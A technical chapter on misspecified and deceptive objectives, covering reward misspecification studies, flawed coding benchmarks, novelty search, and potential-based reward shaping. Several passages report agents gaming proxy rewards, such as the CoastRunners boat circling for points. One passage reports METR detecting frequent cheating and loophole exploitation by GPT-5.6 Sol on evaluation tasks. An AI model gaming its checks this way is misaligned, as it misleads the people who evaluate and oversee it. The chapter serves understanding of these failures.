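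Which failure occurred depends on how tall the search could make its bodies, as a rough calculation shows. When a uniform pole topples about its base, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's height. Over ten seconds, a 2-metre pole averages 0.1 metres per second, and a creature shuffling at 0.2 metres per second beats it. A 20-metre pole averages 1 metre per second, which may be faster than any walker. If the search could build bodies of any height, falling would outscore a walker of any given speed, at least until the poles became too tall to land within ten seconds. If the simulator kept bodies short, falling may have been only a local optimum.

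The repair's success doesn't show which failure occurred. Under either diagnosis, the search could find walking creatures once falling earned nothing. The missing test would take little work, because someone could score the walkers from the repaired experiment with the original measure.

Krcah's first experiment has the same weakness. He scored creatures on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few were motionless towers that scored well just by being tall. The small jumpers are a poor comparison for the towers, since a tower that jumped would outscore one of the same height that stood still.

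### Adding search effort

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is the most systematic early test of what happens as a search gets stronger. It uses four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Each task has a true reward, which serves as U, and one or more faulty rewards, which serve as J. Of the nine faulty rewards, some give the right considerations the wrong weights, some replace a consideration with a different measure, and some measure the right thing in only part of the environment.

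They trained agents on each J and measured both rewards. They strengthened the search mainly by enlarging the neural network that chose the actions, increasing its number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, each in one environment.

| Environment | Faulty rewards | U fell | U fell suddenly |
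|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sudden falls came with a change in behaviour. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway, J was average speed, and U depended mainly on commute time. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average commute time also rose because the stopped cars never arrived. A designer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

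U can fall without J rising. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent act more precisely, U declined while J stayed about the same. Giving the COVID agent better information through more testing had a similar but smaller effect. A designer who recorded only J would have missed both declines.

The type of extra effort also matters, because a test that varies only one kind can miss the problem. One Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. Pan and colleagues list it among the cases without misalignment, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, U first rose with J and then fell.

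Pan and colleagues also asked whether J and U disagreed because they were poorly correlated to begin with. They measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy they checked, and it was positive in most cases, including some in which U later fell. Only the task that rewarded average speed had a negative correlation. A positive correlation therefore does not rule out a misspecified score, because it describes only the behaviour in the sample, and a stronger search may produce behaviour outside it.

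Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on whose purpose U represents. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall, even after counting hospital visits at $1,350 each. This is a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but one who cares more about safety might prefer it.

When nobody can measure U continually, Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each new policy with a trusted one and flagging large differences in behaviour. They tested three such detectors on five tasks. They rated each detector by how likely it was to rank a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The ratings ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. These figures are imprecise because each task had only 10 to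 23 policies.

These experiments used agents trained for a single simulated task, so they show that U can fall as search gets stronger, but they don't show how often this happens in current systems. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues used more recent cases to argue that models trained on internet-scale data have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

### Two evaluation scores from 2026

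The same comparison can expose faults in the scores developers use to evaluate AI models. A faulty score can lead people to misjudge what a model can do, but it does not show that the model learned from a faulty reward, because the score may not be a training objective.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Because the audit covered only problems that o3 had not solved consistently, this rate isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark.

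In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not in the problem description, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

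J gives its maximum score to at least one wanted solution, because the tests came from the original programmers' fixes, which are correct and pass them. But it wrongly gives no credit to other correct solutions. A search guided by such a test would get no signal until it hit on the right name. Someone who scored one of the correct fixes that the tests reject as a reference solution might wrongly conclude that J's best solution was unwanted.

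OpenAI also found that high scores could be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model's written reasoning roughly identified the software release that had introduced it. The model's training data had apparently included material about the fix. OpenAI reports its own models' results on the benchmark it was auditing, but the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

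OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are again too strict, but others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers named this second problem as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review assisted by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Like the sorting program that returned an empty list, an incomplete fix that passes every test has the highest possible J, so J is misspecified on these tasks.

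In June 2026, the research group METR tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received sensitive information.

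METR normally counts a run that breaks the rules or exploits a loophole as a failure. R&D World reports that this method gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that excluding those runs discarded data from some of the most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

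The largest figure uses J, the automatic check, in place of U. The smallest, 11.3 hours, comes closer to U because it gives no credit for exploits, but it could be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success and make the figure too high.

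## Using novelty search when the score misleads

When an objective is deceptive, the designer can keep the same definition of success but needs to change how the search chooses where to go next.

Older remedies keep J as the guide but weaken its influence. Fitness sharing lowers a candidate's score when the population contains many similar candidates. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score. Some researchers train on a series of easier tasks before the real one. Lehman and Stanley reply that a method guided by J can still fail when J has many local optima, and that a designer who sets easier tasks must already know the stepping stones. Novelty search selects candidates without using J.

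### The algorithm

The designer first chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it could be the two coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run each new candidate and record its behaviour description.
2. Measure the distance from this description to those of the current population and of an *archive*, which stores earlier candidates that were unusual when they first appeared.
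3. Average the distances to the k nearest descriptions. This average is the candidate's novelty.
4. Breed from the most novel candidates, as a genetic algorithm breeds from the fittest.
5. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
6. Check each candidate against the success test, and stop when one passes.

The formula for novelty is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

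where μ₁ is the nearest description to that of candidate x, μ₂ is the second nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15 and found that moderate changes to it made little difference. They print the sum as starting from i = 0, which would add one distance too many. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, start it from 1.

Suppose a novelty search on landscape A, the deceptive row of nine states, uses the state's number as the behaviour description, with k set to 2, and has visited and stored states 0 to 3. From state 3 it can produce a candidate at state 2 or state 4. The two stored states nearest to state 4 are at distances of 1 and 2, so its novelty is 1.5. State 2 is already in the archive, at a distance of 0, and its next nearest neighbour is 1 away, so its novelty is 0.5. The search therefore chooses state 4, even though J is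 0 there and 2 at state 2. Once the archive contains state 4, state 5 has a novelty of 1.5 and every visited state has 0.5. The same is true at each further step, so the search crosses the states that score 0 and reaches state 8, where U is 10, whereas the hillclimber stopped at state 0, where U is 4.

The archive keeps the search from cycling back to regions the population has left, which would otherwise soon look new again. In their 2008 experiments, Lehman and Stanley adjusted the threshold for entry during the search. They lowered it by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and raised it by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that time. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its novelty.

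The measure of distance affects which candidates rank as most novel. Lehman and Stanley used ordinary distance in 2008 and squared distance in 2011. Suppose k is 2, one candidate's neighbours are 1 and 5 away, and another's are both 3.5 away. The second candidate is more novel by ordinary distance, averaging 3.5 against 3, but the first is more novel by squared distance, averaging 13 against 12.25.

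### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in two mazes. A neural network steers the robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to obstacles and four that indicate the rough direction of the goal. The robot has 400 time steps to reach the goal. The networks come from NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

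Both mazes have dead ends that lead towards the goal. In the medium maze, a robot can score higher than one stuck in a dead end by going partway along a more difficult, winding path. In the hard maze, the search has to produce robots that finish much further from the goal before it finds one that reaches it.

The written objective was

J = 300 − d

where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal. The constant keeps every score positive. For novelty search, the behaviour description was the robot's final position. A third version of NEAT gave each robot a random score, so J and novelty had no influence on which robots bred. All other settings were the same. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, and counted a robot as successful if it finished within five units of the goal.

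| Maze | Selection by | Runs that succeeded | Average evaluations to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | J | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random score | 21 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | J | 3 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Random score | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting robots by their distance from the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. A later passage of the 2011 paper reports four successes for J on this maze, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

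Novelty search's benefit came from actively favouring new behaviour, not simply from relaxing the pressure to score well. Random selection relaxes that pressure too, but it solved only a tenth of the hard runs. A general lack of diversity is also unlikely to explain J's failure, because NEAT already uses fitness sharing to protect unusual networks.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. On the medium maze, the standard deviation for novelty search was 20,447 evaluations, more than the average, so one run could take several times as long as another.

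### Why the maze score is deceptive

A robot that stops exactly at the goal has a J of 300, and a robot that stops anywhere else has a lower J. The best solution under J is therefore the wanted one, and the specification gap is zero. The robots from novelty search serve as the reference solutions that a diagnosis requires. They were reachable, because the same evolutionary method produced them with the same settings, and they had a higher J than any robot in a dead end. The searches that used J therefore failed to find reachable robots with a higher J.

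Lehman and Stanley plotted where the robots stopped in typical runs. Robots selected by J clustered around the local optima, while those selected by novelty were spread much more evenly through both mazes. The clustering suggests that J was misleading rather than merely flat, which low success counts alone wouldn't show, because a flat score wouldn't steer the search toward the dead ends.

The medium maze is a milder case. Every run guided by J eventually escaped the dead ends, but these runs took on average about three times as many evaluations as novelty search. If evaluations take little time or compute, a designer facing a maze like this could wait.

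Novelty search had some knowledge of the task when it solved the mazes. The robots' sensors showed them the direction of the goal, though selection ignored it. The designers also described each robot by its final position, which determines success. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this choice mattered by using the value of J as the behaviour description instead, so that the search favoured robots with unusual scores. This version solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It did worse because J is the same for all robots at the same distance from the goal. A robot halfway along the correct path can have the same score as one in a dead end on the other side of the maze, and if the search has already found the dead end, the robot on the correct path no longer counts as new.

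### A robot that learns to walk

The 2011 paper also tests novelty search on a harder problem, controlling a simulated robot with two legs. The robot's network controls six joint movements using only two inputs, which indicate whether each foot is touching the ground. A trial lasts 15 simulated seconds or until the robot falls. J is the square of the distance between the robot's starting and final positions. The behaviour description records the robot's displacement once a second, so two robots that reach the same place in different ways could count as different.

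Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for selection by J. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from selection by J travelled 6.8. Only three of the 50 runs guided by J produced a robot that travelled more than four metres.

Lehman and Stanley attribute the difference to deception. Early robots fall over almost immediately, and one that starts to swing its legs rhythmically may fall sooner than one that topples forwards. In that case, J penalises the rhythm that walking requires. The results fit this explanation, as 80% of the novelty runs ended with a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the runs guided by J ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

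This evidence is weaker than the maze result in two ways. Lehman and Stanley did not include random selection, so the effect of seeking novelty cannot be separated from the effect of ignoring J. The behaviour description also contained more information than J, because it recorded the whole journey and J used only its end. Lehman and Stanley defend the comparison by arguing that J could not have used the extra information without favouring a particular style of walking.

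Other researchers soon repeated the maze result with different methods. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret did so in 2009 with an algorithm that, unlike NEAT, did not protect diversity or start with small networks. In his experiments, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but the solutions were more exact when he combined novelty with J.

### When there are too many ways to be new

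There are usually far more possible networks than possible behaviours. Infinitely many networks could control a maze robot, but the robot must always stop somewhere inside the walls. Lehman and Stanley give this as their main reason for expecting novelty search to do better than checking every candidate. Once the search has found robots that stop in all the easily reached places, a new robot can behave differently only by getting past an obstacle.

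They tested this explanation by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls. A robot could now leave the maze and stop anywhere in the empty space around it. Each new stopping place counted as novel, though the robot had learned nothing about the route to the goal. The objective was still deceptive, but novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not statistically significantly better than the 2 of 100 for selection by J.

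Novelty search can work with both long and very coarse behaviour descriptions. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, giving a description of 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze without a significant loss of performance. They also divided the maze into grids and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even a two-by-two grid, which distinguishes only four behaviours, was enough to solve the maze consistently. The worst grid, four by four, took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as using the exact position.

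Kistemaker and Whiteson explain these results by asking what information the behaviour description contains. Their central idea is *descendant fitness probability*, the probability that a candidate will have a descendant with a given J after a given number of generations. For simplicity, they assume that each descendant has one parent and differs from it only by mutation. If two candidates have the same probabilities for every J and every number of generations, they have equal prospects, so exploring from both wastes effort. A good behaviour description treats such candidates as the same and distinguishes candidates with different prospects.

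They tested this on an artificial problem in which each candidate consists of four points on a grid of about 100 squares by 100. All the points start in one corner, and the task is to move the first point to the opposite corner. The other three are irrelevant. One point has about 10,000 possible positions, so four points have about 10¹⁶ combinations. When the description included only the relevant point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. With three points, 21 of 70 runs failed to solve the task within two million evaluations, and with all four, 29 failed.

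Kistemaker and Whiteson then shrank the description further by folding the grid along the diagonal from the start to the goal. Each pair of squares that meet in the fold are equally far from the goal and have the same prospects, so the search loses nothing by treating them as identical. The average fell to 27,427 evaluations. However, the number of distinct behaviours is a poor guide by itself. Folding along the other diagonal leaves equally few, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. This fold lays the goal on the starting corner, so a point that reaches the goal has the same description as one that never moved.

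Treating a block of squares as identical slowed the search when the block was larger than a typical mutation. With mutations of up to three squares, two-by-two blocks did no harm, but five-by-five blocks slowed the search significantly. All candidates inside a block look the same, so selection can't favor any of them and the search moves at random until it leaves the block. The maze search may have tolerated much coarser squares because a small change to a network can move a robot's final position a long way.

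The long description's results in the hard maze also have a simpler explanation than Lehman and Stanley's. They credited NEAT, which delays erratic behaviour by trying simple networks before complicated ones. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared descriptions with one and eight positions, and found that a robot's earlier positions in the hard maze were strongly correlated with its final one, so the extra positions added little information. In the medium maze the correlation was weaker, and the shorter description performed better.

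A third maze, shaped like a star, did not fit the pattern. The correlation there was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, but the shorter description made the search much slower. Kistemaker and Whiteson speculate that many robots got stuck in the narrow corridors, so robots with nearly the same final position had different prospects.

Nobody can calculate descendant fitness probability for a difficult problem. Anyone who knew it for every candidate would also know every candidate's J and would not need to search. The designer has to rely on judgement, which can go wrong even in a simple maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good behaviour description "may be as difficult as solving the optimization problem itself". They still see an advantage in describing behaviour over redesigning J, because the designer needs to know which features of behaviour affect success but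 not how they affect it.

### Minimal criteria

In 2010 Lehman and Stanley proposed *minimal criteria novelty search* for behaviour spaces that are too large. The method gives a candidate a novelty of zero unless the candidate meets a basic requirement. The idea comes from natural evolution, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce to continue their lineage. For the maze with missing walls, a suitable requirement might be that the robot stops inside the maze, so a robot that wandered off in a new direction would have a novelty of zero. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that the method can speed up novelty search by using knowledge of the task to shrink the behaviour space.

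A badly chosen requirement can bring deception back. Suppose the designer of landscape A requires a J of at least 1. States 4, 5 and 6 score 0, so they are given zero novelty, and selection no longer favours the only route to state 8. If no candidate in the first generation meets the requirement, all have zero novelty and selection cannot rank them. A requirement is safest when it excludes only behaviour that could not lead to a solution, which is easier to judge for a robot outside a maze than for one that has scored badly.

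### Combining reward and novelty

Pure novelty search also ignores J where J is useful. It has no tendency to improve a solution once it finds one, because a slightly better version of the same behaviour is hardly new. In landscape A, a search needs novelty only to cross the gap, and could then use J to climb from state 7 to state 8.

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested several ways of combining the two. They used an evolution strategy, a method that makes many random changes to a network's parameters, scores each changed version, and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well. Each change received the weight

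w × reward + (1 − w) × novelty

Setting w to 1 gives an ordinary search for reward, and setting it to 0 gives pure novelty search. Conti and colleagues tested both, along with an equal mixture of the two and a version that adapted w during training. The adaptive version started with w at 1, lowered it when reward stopped improving, and raised it when reward improved again. All three versions that used novelty trained several agents at once and compared each with the history of all the others.

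Landscape A shows why the weight matters. From state 3, the search can move left to state 2, which has a J of 2 and a novelty of 0.5, or right to state 4, which has a J of 0 and a novelty of 1.5. The weighted score favours state 4 only if w is below one third, so the search would still move left if it weighted these raw numbers equally. Conti and colleagues avoided part of this problem by converting reward and novelty to ranks before averaging them, which kept the one with larger numbers from dominating.

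In their main test of deception, they rewarded a simulated humanoid for the distance it travelled forwards and placed a three-sided enclosure a short distance in front of it. Walking straight ahead raised the reward but led into the enclosure, and to get further the humanoid had to go around it. The reward was therefore deceptive in the same way as the maze score.

Searching for reward alone got stuck in the trap in all ten runs. Pure novelty search avoided the trap but made slow progress because it explored in every direction. An equal mixture of reward and novelty earned more reward than either alone. The adaptive mixture first entered the trap, then gave more weight to novelty until it escaped, and earned the most reward.

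Without the enclosure, the reward search instead did better than pure novelty and the equal mixture, though pure novelty still learned to walk consistently. The adaptive mixture performed about as well as the reward search, so its ability to explore did little harm when exploration was not needed.

Conti and colleagues also tried the methods on 12 Atari games, with five runs per game. They described behaviour by the contents of the game's memory, 128 numbers at every time step. The table compares each method's median score with that of the reward search.

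| Method | Games with a higher score | Games with an equal score | Games with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure novelty | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Equal mixture | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Adaptive mixture | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The equal mixture improved on the reward search in exactly the five games where Conti and colleagues had already seen the reward search get stuck early, as expected if novelty helps mainly against deception. But some of the improvements are tiny. In Beam Rider the medians were 876.9 and 871.7, a difference that means little with five runs. The novelty measure also favoured longer games, because it added up the differences at every time step, and in some games lasting longer brings a higher score anyway.

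Seaquest is the clearest example. The player controls a submarine that shoots targets and must surface for air. Surfacing interrupts the scoring but allows a much longer game. The reward search learned to dive to the bottom and shoot until the air ran out, for a median score of 960. Pure novelty search learned to surface in all five runs, but its median score was only 1,044.5 because it was not rewarded for shooting well. The equal mixture of reward and novelty scored 2,329.7.

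The adaptive mixture stuck at 960 because it adapted too slowly. Conti and colleagues changed w by 0.05 every 50 generations, and the search lasted 200 generations, so w could hardly fall below 0.8. When they allowed a change every 10 generations, the adaptive mixture did as well as the equal one. An adaptive method still depends on the designer's guess about how long to wait before reducing the weight on J.

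All four methods scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in that game are rare, so its score is closer to flat than misleading, and exploring new memory states did not lead to the first reward in the time available.

### When every trial is expensive

The maze robots needed about 35,000 trials to solve the hard maze. That is acceptable in a fast simulator but not in a laboratory where each trial requires making and testing a material. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) adapts novelty search to such laboratories by predicting which experiment will produce a new result.

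BEACON fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, to the results so far. The model predicts the whole behaviour description, such as a molecule's solubility and stability, and not a single score. The algorithm then draws one plausible version of the relationship between designs and behaviours at random from the model. It scores each possible design by

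α(x) = (1/k) × [dist(g(x), m₁) + … + dist(g(x), mₖ)]

where g(x) is the behaviour that this version predicts for design x, and m₁ to mₖ are the k nearest behaviours from earlier experiments. It runs the experiment with the highest score, adds the result to the data and starts again.

This is the same average distance as in the original algorithm, except that a predicted result replaces the result of a completed trial. For the earlier experiments, BEACON uses the model's estimates instead of the raw measurements, because measurement error can make an ordinary result look new. The random draw encourages the search to try designs the model is uncertain about.

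Tang and colleagues report that BEACON found a wider range of behaviours than several competing methods in the same number of trials, both on benchmark problems and in searches for molecules and porous materials. They divide the possible results into regions, and their main measure, *reachability*, is the fraction of those regions that the search has reached. A search that has reached 30 of 100 regions scores 0.3.

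Coverage is the right measure for a chemist who wants to know what kinds of material are possible. It is less informative for someone with a deceptive objective, because a search could reach 99 regions and miss the one that contains the solution they want. The designer still has to choose the behaviour description. Tang and colleagues allow it to include known quantities such as cost or method of synthesis, so two materials with similar properties can count as different if one is much cheaper to make.

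### Choosing a method

Ordinary optimization is the sensible starting point if J rises along a known route to a good solution. In the open humanoid task and in half of the Atari games, giving novelty a fixed weight made the results worse. A designer who is unsure whether J is helping can run the random-score test from the maze experiments. If selection by J finds no more solutions than random selection, J is not guiding the search, either because it is misleading or because it is flat.

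If J is useful in some places and misleading in others, mixing it with novelty makes better use of it than searching for novelty alone. The adaptive version of this mixture has the best record in Conti and colleagues' experiments, and it lost little performance when the objective was not deceptive. The designer should still check that the weight can change far enough in the time available. Without that check, a failure like the one on Seaquest would look like a limit of the method.

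Pure novelty search is most attractive when J gives almost no useful guidance, the task limits what a candidate can do, and the designer can name the features of behaviour that matter. The enclosed hard maze met all these conditions. It also had a reliable success test. Without one, the search would have produced robots that ended up all over the maze, with no way to pick out a successful one. If the result needs refining, Lehman and Stanley suggest optimizing J from the approximate solution that novelty search finds.

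## Adding guidance without changing the best solution

When a score is misleading or uninformative, a more common remedy than novelty search is *reward shaping*, which keeps J as the guide and adds rewards for intermediate progress. For example, a robot rewarded only at its goal may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, so the designer also rewards each step in the right direction. The arm in the block-stacking project received rewards of this kind for reaching the brick and grasping it.

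Because the additions become part of J, they can change which solution has the highest J. If they do, and the original J was sound, the designer has replaced a search problem with a misspecified objective.

### Two agents that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. For about half of each lap it earned reward for getting closer to the goal, and it lost none while riding away.

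The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) found a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI wanted it to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game doesn't directly reward progress along the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that these points would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

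According to OpenAI, the loop also earned more than any boat could by completing the course normally. J was therefore misspecified. Krakovna and colleagues treat the case as badly designed shaping, with the targets as intermediate rewards on the way to the finish. The targets do play that role, but they were the game's own scoring system, not something OpenAI had added to a sound objective. This affects which remedies could work.

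### Stepping back and forth

Suppose an agent starts 3 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10. The designer adds a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away. Walking straight to the goal earns 3 + 10 = 13. Stepping back and forth between distances 3 and 2 earns 1 every two steps, or 50 in 100 steps, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal. If the episode lasts 100 steps and the agent can count them, it does better still by pacing for 96 steps and then walking to the goal, which earns 48 + 13 = 61.

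A time penalty helps only if it is large enough. In one of Klassen's examples, every move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and each move in the right direction also adds 3. A move forward and a move back together add 3 and subtract 2, so the agent still gains 1 on every round trip.

Another option is to reward each stage of the task only once. This stops the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, if the agent could not reach both a landmark with a one-time reward of 20 and a goal worth 10, it would choose the landmark.

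The simplest repair is to subtract 1 from the agent's reward for each step away from the goal. Pacing for 100 steps now earns 50 − 50 = 0, while walking straight to the goal still earns 13.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its original reward plus

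F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count less unless γ = 1. In the example, the potential is minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, moving from distance 3 to distance 2 earns −2 − (−3) = 1, and moving back earns −1.

To see why this is safe, consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the discounted shaping rewards:

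[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)]

Every potential except the first and last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, and mathematicians say that such a sum *telescopes*. What remains is

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy because the agent does not choose where it starts. If the final potential is zero, every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best. If the episode never ends, the final term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

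The proof that Klassen presents works with single actions instead of whole episodes. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which R is the immediate reward, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

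Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that they are.

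### Final states and discounting

The last potential matters because the agent's actions can determine where an episode ends. Grześ gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent's current state has a potential of 0 and γ is 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for entering the first state and 109 for entering the second, so shaping makes the worse choice look better. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

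The same rule applies when a time limit ends the episode. If the pacing agent's episode stops after 100 steps, the state it stops in must have a potential of zero for that episode. Its last step then earns 0 − (−2) = 2 instead of −1, which raises its total from 0 to 3. Walking to the goal earns 13, so the difference is 10, the same as before the designer added guidance.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the discount factor in F must also match the learner's. Suppose the learner discounts by 0.9 but the designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Each penalty for stepping back comes one step after the reward for stepping forward, so it is discounted more. An agent that steps forward and back forever would receive a discounted total of about 0.53 for making no progress. With the correct formula, each step forward adds 1.2 and each step back subtracts 0.7, which gives a discounted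 total of 3. This equals −Φ(s₀), the same amount that shaping adds for every policy.

Researchers sometimes want to improve Φ while the agent is still learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier result that a changing potential preserves the best policy. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard theorem does not directly cover changing ones. Both positions are reasonable. A changing potential cancels only if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount credited when it arrived, so recalculating Φ between those two moments removes the guarantee.

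### What shaping cannot repair

The proof shows that the original J and the shaped J have the same best policy, whatever U is. An exploit that is best under the original J is therefore still best under the shaped one. In CoastRunners, adding a potential for progress along the course would have left the lagoon as the best place to score points. OpenAI would first have had to replace the points with a reward for finishing the race, and could then have used a potential to guide the boat towards the finish.

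The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn quickly. A potential of minus the distance to the goal would reward a robot in the hard maze for entering a dead end and penalize it for backing out. These rewards and penalties cancel by the end of the episode, so the route to the goal is still best, but a learner that explores too little may never find it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials to set the initial value estimates. Such a learner can therefore correct for a bad potential with enough experience, just as it can correct bad initial estimates.

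The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. If the goal is worth 10 and γ = 0.9, the states 3, 2 and 1 steps away have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. With these values as potentials, every step towards the goal gives a total reward of 0 and every step away gives a negative reward, so the agent never needs to look more than one step ahead. But as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out, calculating this potential requires the solution that the agent is supposed to find. Designers therefore have to approximate it, for example by estimating the remaining distance or the number of subgoals left.

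Potential-based shaping also helps only algorithms that learn from rewards during an episode. It doesn't help an evolutionary search that compares the totals of whole runs, because it changes every total by the same amount if all runs start in the same state. This holds only if the final potential is set to zero, which the maze score doesn't do. Rewarding a robot for every unit it moves closer to the goal, and penalizing it for every unit it moves away, ranks robots in the same order as J = 300 − d. Setting the final potential to zero would remove the advantage of stopping in a dead end, but it would also give the same score to every robot that failed to reach the goal.

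### Step-by-step rewards for language models

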